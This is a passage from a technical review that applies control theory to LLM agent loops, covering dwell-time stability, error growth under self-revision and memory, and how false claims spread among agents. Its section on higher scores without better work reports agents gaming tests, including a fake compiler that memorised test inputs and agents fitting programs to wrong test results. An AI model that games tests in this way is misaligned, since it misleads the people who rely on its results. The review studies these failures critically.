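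The last ingredient is the average dwell time τ_a, the average time between switches. The number of switches in any period of length T may be at most N₀ + T/τ_a, where N₀ allows for occasional bursts. Multiplying the growth at the switches by the decay between them gives

V(t+T) ≤ ν^N₀ e^(−(γ − L_θρ − ln ν/τ_a) T) V(t)

The state converges to zero exponentially, and θ stays bounded, if γ exceeds L_θρ and

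τ_a > ln ν / (γ − L_θρ)

With a decay rate of 1 per second, a jump factor of 2 and no adaptation, switches must be more than 0.69 seconds apart on average. V halves in that time, which offsets one doubling. If adaptation halves the decay rate, the minimum becomes 1.39 seconds. At one switch per second without adaptation, V falls to at most 74 percent of its initial value after one cycle and at most 5 percent after ten. A burst of five extra switches could still temporarily raise V by a factor of 32.

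Because the agent decides when to switch controllers, something must limit how often it switches. Eslami and Yu suggest hysteresis, which requires strong evidence before each change. Suppose a score decides between two controllers, and the agent switches to one at +1 and to the other at −1. If the score can change by at most 1 per second, switches are at least two seconds apart. A language model's preference may have no such limit, because one new sentence in the context can reverse it. A timer in the harness that enforces a minimum time between switches works for any model, but it may delay a necessary switch.

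Theorem 1 applies only when all the controllers have the same resting point. For example, an agent that alternates between a tool that holds a queue at 1,000 jobs and one that holds it at 1,200 won't settle at either. The theorem also doesn't include outside disturbances, so it shows convergence but gives no ISS bound on the effect of wrong readings.

### A simulation without a language model

Eslami and Yu tested their conditions on a linear system with two state variables and two stable modes. The agent was a simple rule that chose the mode from the value of the first variable. They took γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, which gives a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds. They report that the simulated loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds, but the caption of their stability map gives the boundary as about 1.35. A boundary of 1.2 is consistent with the theorem, which can be conservative,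 but 1.35 would contradict it because the theorem guarantees stability for every average dwell time above 1.30.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulated equation is

x'(t) = A_σ x(t) + A_d x(t − τ)

where σ is the active mode and τ the delay. The value 0.609 is the slowest decay rate of the matrix A₂ alone. At zero delay, though, the two terms act together, and the slowest decay rate of A₂ + A_d is only about 0.10. With that rate and the same jump factor, the formula would require almost 8 seconds between switches. The close match between 1.30 and 1.2 may therefore be a coincidence.

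A second test combined adaptation, switching and delay. One run satisfied the paper's sufficient condition for stability and converged, and another violated it and diverged. However, the adapted parameter doesn't appear in the printed equation for x, so the two runs can't show how adaptation affects the state. The paper also calls the condition a reliable early sign of instability. The theorem doesn't support this, because a loop that violates a sufficient condition may still be stable, and two runs are too few to establish the claim by experiment.

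### Delay and the stability budget

Information can go out of date while an agent is thinking. For example, permission for an action may expire after the agent decides to take it but before it acts. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, found that checks made only at decision time let through all 4,403 actions that had since become invalid, while a full check at execution blocked them all and allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

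Eslami and Yu treat delay as a reduction in the decay rate. If τ̄ is the largest total delay from sensing, reasoning, tool calls and other decisions, the rate falls from γ to γ − βτ̄, where β measures how sensitive the loop is to old information. With γ = 1, β = 2.5 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the rate is 0.5, and a jump factor of 2 again requires 1.39 seconds between switches. In their simulated system, with γ = 0.609 and β = 2.5, the guarantee no longer holds once the delay reaches 0.24 seconds. A system with the same structure would have to react about twenty times more slowly to tolerate a five-second call to a language model.

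Adding the other activities gives what they call a stability budget:

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c

The terms on the right stand for adaptation, changes of goal or design, delay, switching between controllers, and rearrangement of the workflow. η bounds how fast goals and designs change, and L_d is the sensitivity to those changes. The last two terms each have their own jump factor and average dwell time.

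Suppose that γ = 1, adaptation contributes 0.2, changes of goal 0.1 and delay 0.25. A controller switch every three seconds and a new workflow every ten, each with a jump factor of 2, add 0.23 and 0.07. The total is 0.85, so the condition holds. If a new model takes twice as long to answer, the delay term rises to 0.5 and the total to 1.10. Switching controllers only every six seconds brings the total back below 1, to 0.98. The team that selects the model and the team that sets the switching rule may each consider its own choice safe, so someone has to keep track of the total.

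### A contradiction in the general theorem

Eslami and Yu base the full budget on their Theorem 2, whose premises conflict. The theorem's state χ combines the plant's state x, the agent's memory m, the adapted parameters θ and the design variables d. Premise A1 requires the Lyapunov function V to be at least a fixed positive multiple of |χ|². Premise A2 requires V to fall at rate γ while θ and d are frozen.

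If one parameter is frozen at θ = 1 and the multiple in A1 is also 1, A1 implies that V is always at least 1, whatever x and m do. But A2 implies that V falls exponentially to zero. With γ = 1, it would fall from 10 to below 0.5 in three seconds. The same contradiction arises for every non-zero value of θ or d, so the premises can hold only if θ and d are always zero. This excludes the adaptation and redesign that the theorem is meant to cover.

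Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its Lyapunov functions depend only on the size of x. Similarly, making V measure only x and m repairs most of Theorem 2. The budget still guarantees that x and m converge. The parameters and goals no longer have to reach zero, but the harness must keep them within a range where the budget's constants are valid.

The delay premise, A5, needs another correction. It bounds the effect of delay by a fixed multiple of the present V. When an error passes through zero, V is almost zero too, but a late reading still reflects the earlier, larger error, so the effect of delay can exceed any fixed multiple of V. The separate result on delay and switching avoids this problem by using the recent history of the state instead of its present value.

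Memory is still an obstacle after these repairs, since m has to converge to a resting value. In the linear version of the model, Eslami and Yu assume that memory fades by itself, which a false statement in an agent's notes file doesn't do. Lasting notes could be treated as parameters, which don't have to converge, but the loop would then have to be stable for every possible note. It is unstable with the earlier note saying that the team wants no more changes to the number of workers, because that note sets K to 0 and lets the backlog grow. The model also sets the term for ambiguous language to zero, so it doesn't account for the agent misreading an instruction.

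### Supervising a controller or replacing it

The supervisor design is less affected by a slow model. If the fast controller reads the state directly, a slow model delays only the choice of controller, whereas a slow model that chooses every action itself delays every correction. Theorem 1 holds for any sequence of choices that respects the dwell time, even if the model bases each one on old information. A model that needs three seconds per call can't switch more than once every three seconds, which helps to satisfy the dwell-time condition.

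Legged robots need frequent control decisions. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) uses a policy that runs 50 times a second above a joint controller that runs 200 times a second. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that controlling legged robots directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the language models they tested made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

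They therefore paused the simulator while each model generated its response, which removed the delay from the test. Even so, no model that controlled the G1's joints could make it stand up. When the models wrote a control program instead, several kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra lasted only about five seconds when it directly controlled a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second.

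Robot arms fixed to a table can wait between commands without falling over. The same article describes tests in which Astra chose hand positions and a lower layer worked out the joint movements. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Since the arm stays still between commands, the failures are more likely to come from poor precision or force control than from instability.

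A stable fast loop doesn't guarantee that a supervisor's advice is good. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a pretrained policy that turned camera images and instructions into arm movements. This worked far better than direct control, where the best model completed 5.5 percent of tasks, but the policy did better still without a supervisor. Older models interfered and lost most of the policy's benefit. The best recent models recovered most of it and helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do alone.

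Since then, language models have improved quickly at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated G1, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. With a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent of attempts across 16 tasks, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

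These results make it hard to argue that language models are too weak to control robots, but they are weaker evidence about stability. Artificial Analysis describes its test as direct control, but the models worked through coding tools and could keep programs written during five practice episodes. A program can react between calls to the model, so a high score doesn't show that the model's own reactions kept the robot upright. A success rate also doesn't measure how far a push or a wrong reading would move the robot from its path, which an ISS bound would limit.

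The supervisor design is easier to justify for machines that can fall, because the fast controller can correct errors while the model is still computing its output. For a slow process that is stable by itself, direct control may be safe enough, and it doesn't require building a second controller. An agent that edits code or answers email usually has no proven controller beneath it to supervise, and nobody has a decay rate or a jump factor to use in the budget.

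## How errors grow when one agent acts on its own results

To measure a gain or a decay rate for an agent that writes text, an experimenter needs a distance between texts. One option is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. Another is the distance between the texts' embeddings. The experimenter can also have a person or a model judge how wrong a text is, or let the agent finish and compare the outcomes.

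These measures can disagree badly. Suppose the agent that manages the job queue should send the command set_workers(count=13). Writing either 12 or 93 instead changes one character out of 21, but 12 leaves the team one worker short, while 93 starts 80 too many. The request "run thirteen machines" differs from the command in almost every character but means the same thing.

For lists of numbers, any two norms differ by at most a constant factor, so the choice of norm changes a gain but not whether errors decay to zero. Distances between texts don't have this property, because changing one digit can alter a number by any power of ten. An agent's errors can therefore shrink in edit distance while their effects grow.

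### Repeated revision

The simplest loop has no environment: a model revises a text, then revises its own revision. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured the edit distance between successive versions as a share of the abstract's length. At the model's default setting, the average change in round t, counting from zero, was close to

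Δ(t) = 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks to 40 percent of its previous value each round. The constant means the model keeps changing about 0.7 percent of the text, or about ten characters in a 1,500-character abstract. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the average change fell from 5.9 percent in the first round to 0.03 percent in the tenth.

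At temperature 0, the model returned each abstract unchanged at least once, after 2.6 rounds on average. In the last round, however, it changed four abstracts that it had earlier left alone, so an unchanged abstract was not always a fixed point. The prompt's instructions to keep any sentence that is already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing also favour convergence.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, instead measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments. The model, deepseek-r1:8b at temperature 0.8, started with one sentence about music's power to connect people and repeatedly rewrote its own output. When the prompt asked it to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly, successive versions over 50 rounds had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original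 levelled off near 0.75. When the prompt asked for a summary that negated the main idea, successive versions had similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the text never settled in one region of the embedding space.

The contrast shows that the prompt can matter as much as the model, but each prompt was run only once. Tacheny calls the negation loop's movement unbounded, but it can't literally be, because every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1. The measurement guarantees boundedness, as with the clipped values discussed under input-to-state stability (ISS).

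Neither experiment measures how an error changes as the loop repeats. Measuring that would require starting two copies of the loop from texts that differ by one planted mistake and tracking the difference between their outputs.

### Settled wording and correct content

Wu and colleagues instruct the model to preserve every number. If a draft has 93 where it should have 13, a model that follows this instruction perfectly will keep the 93 in every later round. The changes in wording shrink by 60 percent a round while the factual error stays the same, so the same loop has a multiplier of about 0.4 for style and 1 for facts.

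Wu and colleagues checked quality on ten abstracts. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the final version every time and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. This is some evidence that the revisions kept the meaning, but comparing versions with the original doesn't test whether the original was right.

In Tacheny's paraphrase loop, even the meaning changed, though no single step looked large. The loop started with a sentence about music connecting people "across cultures and generations". By round 50, this phrase had become "across cultures and time zones", and the sentence also included a claim about centuries of history.

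*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. In a comparison the survey cites, the strongest model was right more often than GPT-3.5 (94 percent of the time versus 66 percent) but corrected a smaller share of its errors (16.7 percent versus 26.8 percent).

A good model also has more right answers to spoil. Let x be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that a round of revision corrects, and h the share of right answers that it ruins. Then

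x(t+1) = (1 − c) x(t) + h (1 − x(t))

In that comparison, revision does net harm in the first round if h exceeds about 1.1 percent for the strongest model, or about 14 percent for GPT-3.5. If the strongest model changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones each round, and c and h stay the same, the loop is stable but its error rate climbs from 6 percent towards 10.7 percent.

### The error floor

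Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, give a general form of this calculation. They consider agents that write lessons from their experience into a memory, which then shapes their later work. Let V, between 0 and 1, be how far the agent's performance with its current memory falls short of the best possible. Each round removes at least a fraction γ of the shortfall on average, while false or harmful lessons add at most ν:

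E[ V(t+1) | history ] ≤ (1 − γ) V(t) + ν

Applying this T times bounds the mean error e:

e(T) ≤ (1 − γ)^T e(0) + (ν/γ) (1 − (1 − γ)^T)

With γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, a mean error of 0.65 falls to at most 0.29 after ten rounds and to at most ν/γ = 0.25 in the long run. The revision example fits the same pattern, with γ = c + h and ν = h.

Like the bound for the backlog loop e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + d, this bound limits the lasting error to five times the lasting disturbance. It has the form of an ISS bound, but it limits only the average error. A mean error of 0.25 can result from half of all runs ending with no error and half with an error of 0.5. Because the input ν comes partly from the model itself, the bound also needs a limit on ν that holds however bad the memory has become.

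The inequality alone doesn't prove that any error must remain, because a process that corrects everything at once also satisfies it. ν/γ is a floor only if harmful lessons keep adding error at every reachable state, so that the same expression also bounds the mean from below. Chen and colleagues state this as a separate condition, which one can test by comparing the error in one round with the error in the next. If the two bounds coincide, the mean error settles at ν/γ.

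In their tests, agents without reflection ended with a risk of 0.65, and agents that saved every lesson ended with 0.42. When the model itself decided which lessons to keep, the risk was 0.28, and when an outside check had to confirm an improvement first, it was 0.14. The order agrees with the theory, since a better filter should lower ν. But a single final figure can't confirm the formula, because a floor of 0.42 fits both γ = 0.1 with ν = 0.042 and γ = 0.5 with ν = 0.21. The 0.42 may also not be a floor if the error was still falling.

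The theory did better for the agents with the outside check. This experiment used Overcooked, a cooking game in which a program can calculate exactly how many moves remain until the next delivery. Chen and colleagues used three runs to estimate how often the check accepted a lesson and how much an accepted lesson helped. They then predicted the risk over time in two runs they had not used, with a typical error of 0.032. Two runs are few, and most tasks have no such program, but the theory did predict how fast an agent's errors decay.

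### Why reading the text may not be enough

The outside check can tell a helpful lesson from a harmful one in cases where even a cleverer judge of text can't. Suppose an agent considers saving the lesson "retry failed requests at once". As in the earlier passivity example, retrying helps if the server lost a message and does harm if the server is overloaded. If everything the agent has read is the same in both environments, a judge that sees only the text must treat the lesson the same way in both.

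Suppose the error is 0.4 in each of two environments, and the lesson halves it to 0.2 in one but moves it halfway to 1, to 0.7, in the other. Rejecting the lesson leaves both errors at 0.4, while accepting it raises the average to 0.45. Chen and colleagues prove that for such a pair, with a starting error of at most one half, no rule based on text alone can lower the expected error in both environments. If the agent checks the actual result, it accepts the lesson only where it helps, and the error goes to zero in both.

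The gain from letting agents select their own lessons shows that the text in those games held some clues. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which concerns the worst case. Those agents still accepted 34.5 percent of harmful lessons, compared with 6.2 percent with the outside check. On 500 software repairs with the model Kimi K2.5, pairs of agents that saved every lesson solved 58.4 percent, while the full system with the check solved 72.2 percent.

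### Mistakes that stay in the history

In a longer task, an agent's earlier answers become part of its input even if nobody asks it to revise them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of mistakes in those answers. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Before testing a model at turn 100, they rewrote its earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They scored only whether the model did the latest addition correctly, so earlier errors in the total didn't count against it.

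Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better. The largest were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained errors. Only the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering held steady, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In a simple model of this effect, the chance of an error is 0.02 + b f, where f is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. If b is below 1, the error rate approaches 0.02/(1 − b), which is 4 percent for b = 0.5 and 20 percent for b = 0.9. If b is 1, the error rate keeps rising until nearly every answer is wrong. When b is just below 1, the rate approaches its limit very slowly, because each new answer changes f less as the history grows. With b = 0.9, on average 8 percent of answers are wrong after 100 steps and 11 percent after 1,000, so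 an experiment of ordinary length could hardly distinguish this loop from an unstable one.

In real models, the damage probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance dropped by 10 to 42 percent after one mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five, so five mistakes did more damage than one, but far less than five times as much. On a test of hard science questions, more than 75 percent of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. With a single earlier mistake, picking at random among three wrong options would repeat it a third of the time.

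The carried value can behave differently from the chance of new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a long list of records and number each answer. Without intervention, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The error neither grew nor faded, as in the backlog example with g = 1.

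When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval also tried a harder case, with a block of irrelevant text before each record. The irrelevant text alone made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. No run went wrong with a correct reminder at every step, but 19 runs had errors when neutral text of the same length took the reminder's place. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable, and only four of the 15 runs that needed one then stayed correct to the end.

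A harness can count records itself, so it could easily supply this reminder, but it can't do the same for a conclusion the agent drew from a long document. Another remedy is to shorten the history. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the latest turns reduced the harm from old mistakes, but their task needs nothing older than the last total. Telling models to recheck their work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and contained their own mistakes.

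Errors in full agent tasks are harder to measure because someone has to decide which steps were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. They had searched for signs of repeated mistakes, so these are rough estimates. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found errors in 79 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs on one set of tool-using tasks and 96 percent on another, and the agent often failed to recover.

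Whether an agent recovers also depends on its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because failed programs and tests exposed them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen noticed their errors but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. A decay rate measured on programming tasks therefore depends on the model, the harness and the compiler, so it may not carry over to other work.

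### Higher scores without better work

Feedback from the environment helps only if it measures the right thing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both write and judge revisions of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell at the end. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, which suggests that a shared history led both to misread the criteria in the same way.

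The backlog agent with the faulty counter had a similar problem, but its counter's error stayed fixed at 100 jobs. A writer that keeps whatever scores well selects for texts that the judge overrates, so the measurement error can grow as the loop runs.

Newer agents show the same pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic improvement loop that raised an agent's score by changing its wording but didn't change its precision at finding defects. In *COBALT* (2026), recent models that received incorrect test results often changed their programs to fit those results.

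*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements. Coding agents worked on 30 large programs, from a text parser to an operating system, and could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the features that the visible tests checked separately. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Further rounds of work didn't close the gap, and it widened for several agents and search methods.

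Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because an unfinished program written without cheating would also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones. They did find deliberate cheating, including a fake 2,900-line compiler that had memorised the test inputs. The cause of the gap matters less for the loop's stability than how the errors changed. The visible error fell to nearly zero while the hidden error remained, so the agent no longer received any signal that could reduce the hidden error.

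How long such an error lasts depends on where the agent stores it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a misleading explanation within one round of revision may spoil one answer, but a misleading instruction saved to a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers. However, a saved instruction is easy to inspect and undo.

### Loops that never end

An agent can also run forever even when every error stays bounded. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. In one project the paper examines, a planner asks a model for a plan, discards any reply the program can't read, and asks again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so if the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, the planner keeps requesting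 new replies, each of which costs money.

In control terms, the total money spent is a state that never decays. At one cent a call and one call a second, it grows by 36 dollars an hour, even if the rest of the loop is at a stable equilibrium. A loop that runs until the model stops it may look safe in testing. If the model stops with a probability of 0.2 after each call, the average run takes five calls, and a run of more than 100 practically never happens. But if an input reduces this probability to zero, the loop never ends.

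Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for such loops and applied it to 6,549 agent projects. Manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up unlimited charges for model calls, but only 19 involved a growing context or other state. A test that checks only for growth would miss most of them. The figures come from reading code, so they show which failures are possible, not how often they occur. The program also missed some cases, so 47 is a lower bound on the number of affected projects.

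Many agent frameworks can limit the number of turns, but the limit has to cover the whole loop. If an inner agent may take ten turns and an outer program restarts it until a judge accepts the result, the inner limit doesn't bound the total. Adding a limit of five restarts would allow six runs, or at most 60 turns.

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping a revision loop once successive versions hardly differ. This rule would also stop a planner that keeps receiving the same unreadable plan, but not one of the failed shopping agents in Sinha and colleagues' examples, which kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Because each query was new, only a cap on calls, time or money would have ended the run.

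## How errors spread among several agents

In a team, each agent's environment includes the other agents, who can repeat an agent's error back to it in different words, so that it looks like independent confirmation. In the network version of the small-gain condition, every link between agents has a gain, and errors stay bounded if the matrix of gains has a spectral radius below 1. Several studies from 2026 apply such spectral measures to teams of language-model agents and compare them with data.

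### Infection and recovery

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow their model from epidemiology. They follow a single false claim and let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. In each round, an agent that held the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. Every infected agent whose messages it reads has one chance to pass the claim on, with probability β, the infection rate. If these chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail is a product, so

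s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [ 1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t)) ]

where j runs over the agents that agent i reads. Early on, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible, which leaves

s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s_i(t) + β Σ_j s_j(t)

Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and 0 otherwise. The list of probabilities is then multiplied each round by (1 − δ)I + βA, whose largest eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. The claim spreads at first if this exceeds 1, that is, if

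β ρ(A) > δ

In a team of five where each agent reads the other four, ρ(A) = 4. With β = 0.05, the claim grows by 10 percent a round if δ = 0.1 and shrinks by 10 percent if δ = 0.3.

This is the small-gain condition in another form. An agent that drops a claim with probability δ each round holds it for 1/δ rounds on average, so it passes the claim along each link about β/δ times. The gain matrix is therefore (β/δ)A, and its spectral radius exceeds 1 exactly when βρ(A) exceeds δ.

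To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave teams of five agents a random codeword and recorded which outputs contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The table adds the spectral radius and growth factor calculated from these estimates.

| Layout | ρ(A) | β | δ | Predicted early growth per round | Agents reached | Typical error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one hub, four others) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% | 0.03 |
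| Mesh (all read all) | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% | 0.04 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Chain with random backward links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 2.45 | 82% | 0.07 |

The curves fit well, but this is weak evidence because each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four averages. The early phase that the threshold describes is also very short in such small teams. If the number of agents holding a claim grows 2.34 times per round, the claim spreads from one agent to all five in less than two rounds.

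### A chain with spectral radius 0

The result for the chain contradicts the threshold. Each agent reads only the one before it, so the layout has no cycle and its spectral radius ρ(A) is 0. The condition for spread, βρ(A) > δ, fails because δ is 0.005, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents.

The threshold is at fault, not the equation it comes from. If the first agent starts with the codeword, the full equation with β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005 predicts that an average of 93 percent of the agents have it after four rounds. As in the earlier example of five agents passing on a report, a spectral radius of 0 does not limit how far an error travels in a single pass down the chain. The threshold is right in the very long run, because the codeword does disappear from the model. But the first agent's probability of holding it halves only about every 138 rounds, and the experiment lasted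 five.

The data for layouts with cycles don't test the threshold, because recovery is so close to zero. In the mesh, the condition could fail only if β were below 0.025/4, or about 0.006, and the fitted value is about 60 times as large. A low recovery rate is unsurprising for a meaningless codeword, since agents have no reason to reject it. Agents might recover much faster from a false statement that contradicts their other evidence.

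Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs with a defence that splits messages into single claims and blocks those it judges false. Across six combinations of team and defence, the final share of infected agents ranged from 4 to 80 percent, but βρ(A) − δ was always positive. Its size was more informative than its sign, at 0.65 and 0.68 in the two undefended teams, where infection was highest, and at most 0.15 in the other four combinations. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

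Another simplification is to use the same β on every link. In a star with one supervisor and three workers, the linear model then predicts that a claim planted at the supervisor starts off √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as one planted at a worker. In tests with two common frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, the final infection rates differed between the two cases by factors of 6.3 and 10.3. Workers probably adopt a supervisor's statements more readily than the supervisor adopts theirs, so a useful gain matrix would need a separate entry for each direction.

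### Fresh errors and old ones

A spectral radius concerns errors that are already in the network. Agents also make new errors, which can add up even if no link amplifies them. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, encountered this problem when trying to predict which layout of agents would make the largest errors.

They start from a matrix P in which each agent divides its attention equally among the agents it reads, and compute

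M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹ = I + 0.9P + 0.81P² + …

This is the sum from the network small-gain theorem, with 0.9P as the gain matrix. The factor 0.9 is an assumption and is the same for every layout. If every agent reads at least one other, each row of P sums to 1 and the spectral radius of M is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For a one-way chain it is 1. By this measure, the chain is the safest layout, and a star and a mesh are equally safe.

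In the experiment, agents updated a small record twelve times by fixed arithmetic rules. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge that combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents saw one another's proposals, revised their own and voted. Over 100 trials of each arrangement, the total distance from the correct value averaged 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

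Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1 between prediction and result, which means the predicted ranking was exactly backwards. Because the measure ranks the star and the mesh equally, −0.87 would be more accurate. The difference between the star's and the mesh's results could easily be due to chance, since individual trials varied by about 950. The chain's much larger error is the reliable finding.

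Their explanation is that the chain accumulates fresh errors. Suppose each step adds a random error of typical size 1 and carries old errors forward unchanged (g = 1 in the rule e(t+1) = g e(t) + d). Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error after t steps is √t, or about 3.5 after twelve steps. With g = 0.8 it would level off at about 1.7. Averaging four independent attempts at each step halves the typical fresh error, and so the total. The predicted ratio between the chain and either of the other layouts is therefore 2, and the observed ratios were 1.77 and 1.69.

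This also explains why the spectral measure failed. All three teams carried the record forward through twelve steps, but P includes those steps only for the chain. For the star and the mesh, P covers only the consultation within a single step. When written out in full, all three workflows are free of cycles, and M has a spectral radius of 1 for each. The workflows differ in the size of the fresh errors, which the small-gain formula includes in the disturbance d rather than in M.

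The averaging argument is imperfect because the judge and the vote choose or recompute an answer instead of averaging, and because copies of one model tend to share mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. A correlation of about 0.09 between the agents' errors would lower the predicted ratio from 2 to 1.77, and identical errors would lower it to 1. The layouts also differ in the number of model calls per step, with one in the chain, five in the star and eight in the mesh.

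The errors also look too large to come from accumulation alone. The rules multiply the value by 1.25 when it is below 70 and by 0.75 otherwise, with some further adjustments, so a correctly updated value stays between about 34 and 116. Two such values can differ by at most about 80 at any step, or about 1,000 in total over twelve steps, and all three averages are higher than that. Unless the runs started far outside the 34 to 116 range, some agents must have broken the rules badly, perhaps by continuing to multiply by 1.25 after the value had passed 70. An error of this kind grows by a quarter at each step, so some of the total probably came from amplifying old errors.

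Parks and Alharthi propose a corrected measure that multiplies the spectral radius by a factor for averaging. A factor of one half lowers the star and the mesh from 10 to 5 and leaves the chain at 1, so the chain still ranks as safest. Another of their measures, the condition number of M, correctly ranked the layouts by how far the final value moved when they changed the starting value by 15. But a random ranking of three layouts has a one-in-six chance of being correct. The experiment also used only one model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one task.

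### A threshold that every network exceeds

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studies how preferences spread when agents judge one another's work. Each agent chooses among five answering strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. When a judge prefers one of two answers, the agent multiplies the winning strategy's weight by 1.08 and the losing strategy's weight by 0.96. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how far the agent's weights have moved, as a fraction of their original size, and enters the result in a matrix Γ.

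Liu sets each diagonal entry of the matrix Γ to 1, because an agent keeps its own preferences. A matrix with no negative entries and 1s on its diagonal has a spectral radius of at least 1, however weakly the agents influence one another. Almost any team whose members all judge each other therefore meets Liu's criterion for a "cascade", a spectral radius above 1. The spectral radius was 1.391 for three copies of one model, 1.296 for a mixed team of three models, and still about 1.19 when coin tosses replaced the judges.

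Liu acknowledges the problem and suggests removing the diagonal in future work. Removing it gives 0.391 for the identical models, 0.296 for the mixed team and 0.002 for a chain. All three are below 1, so by that threshold no team would cascade. Liu divides the change in an agent's weights by the weights themselves, not by the change in the input that caused it, so even these values aren't gains in the control-theory sense.

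A direct test doesn't settle the matter either. Liu let three agents judge one another for 20 rounds, and the diversity of their strategies, measured by entropy, fell by 0.9 to 1.6 percent. But the agents started with equal weights on all five strategies, where entropy is highest, so any change in the weights, even a random one, would have reduced it.

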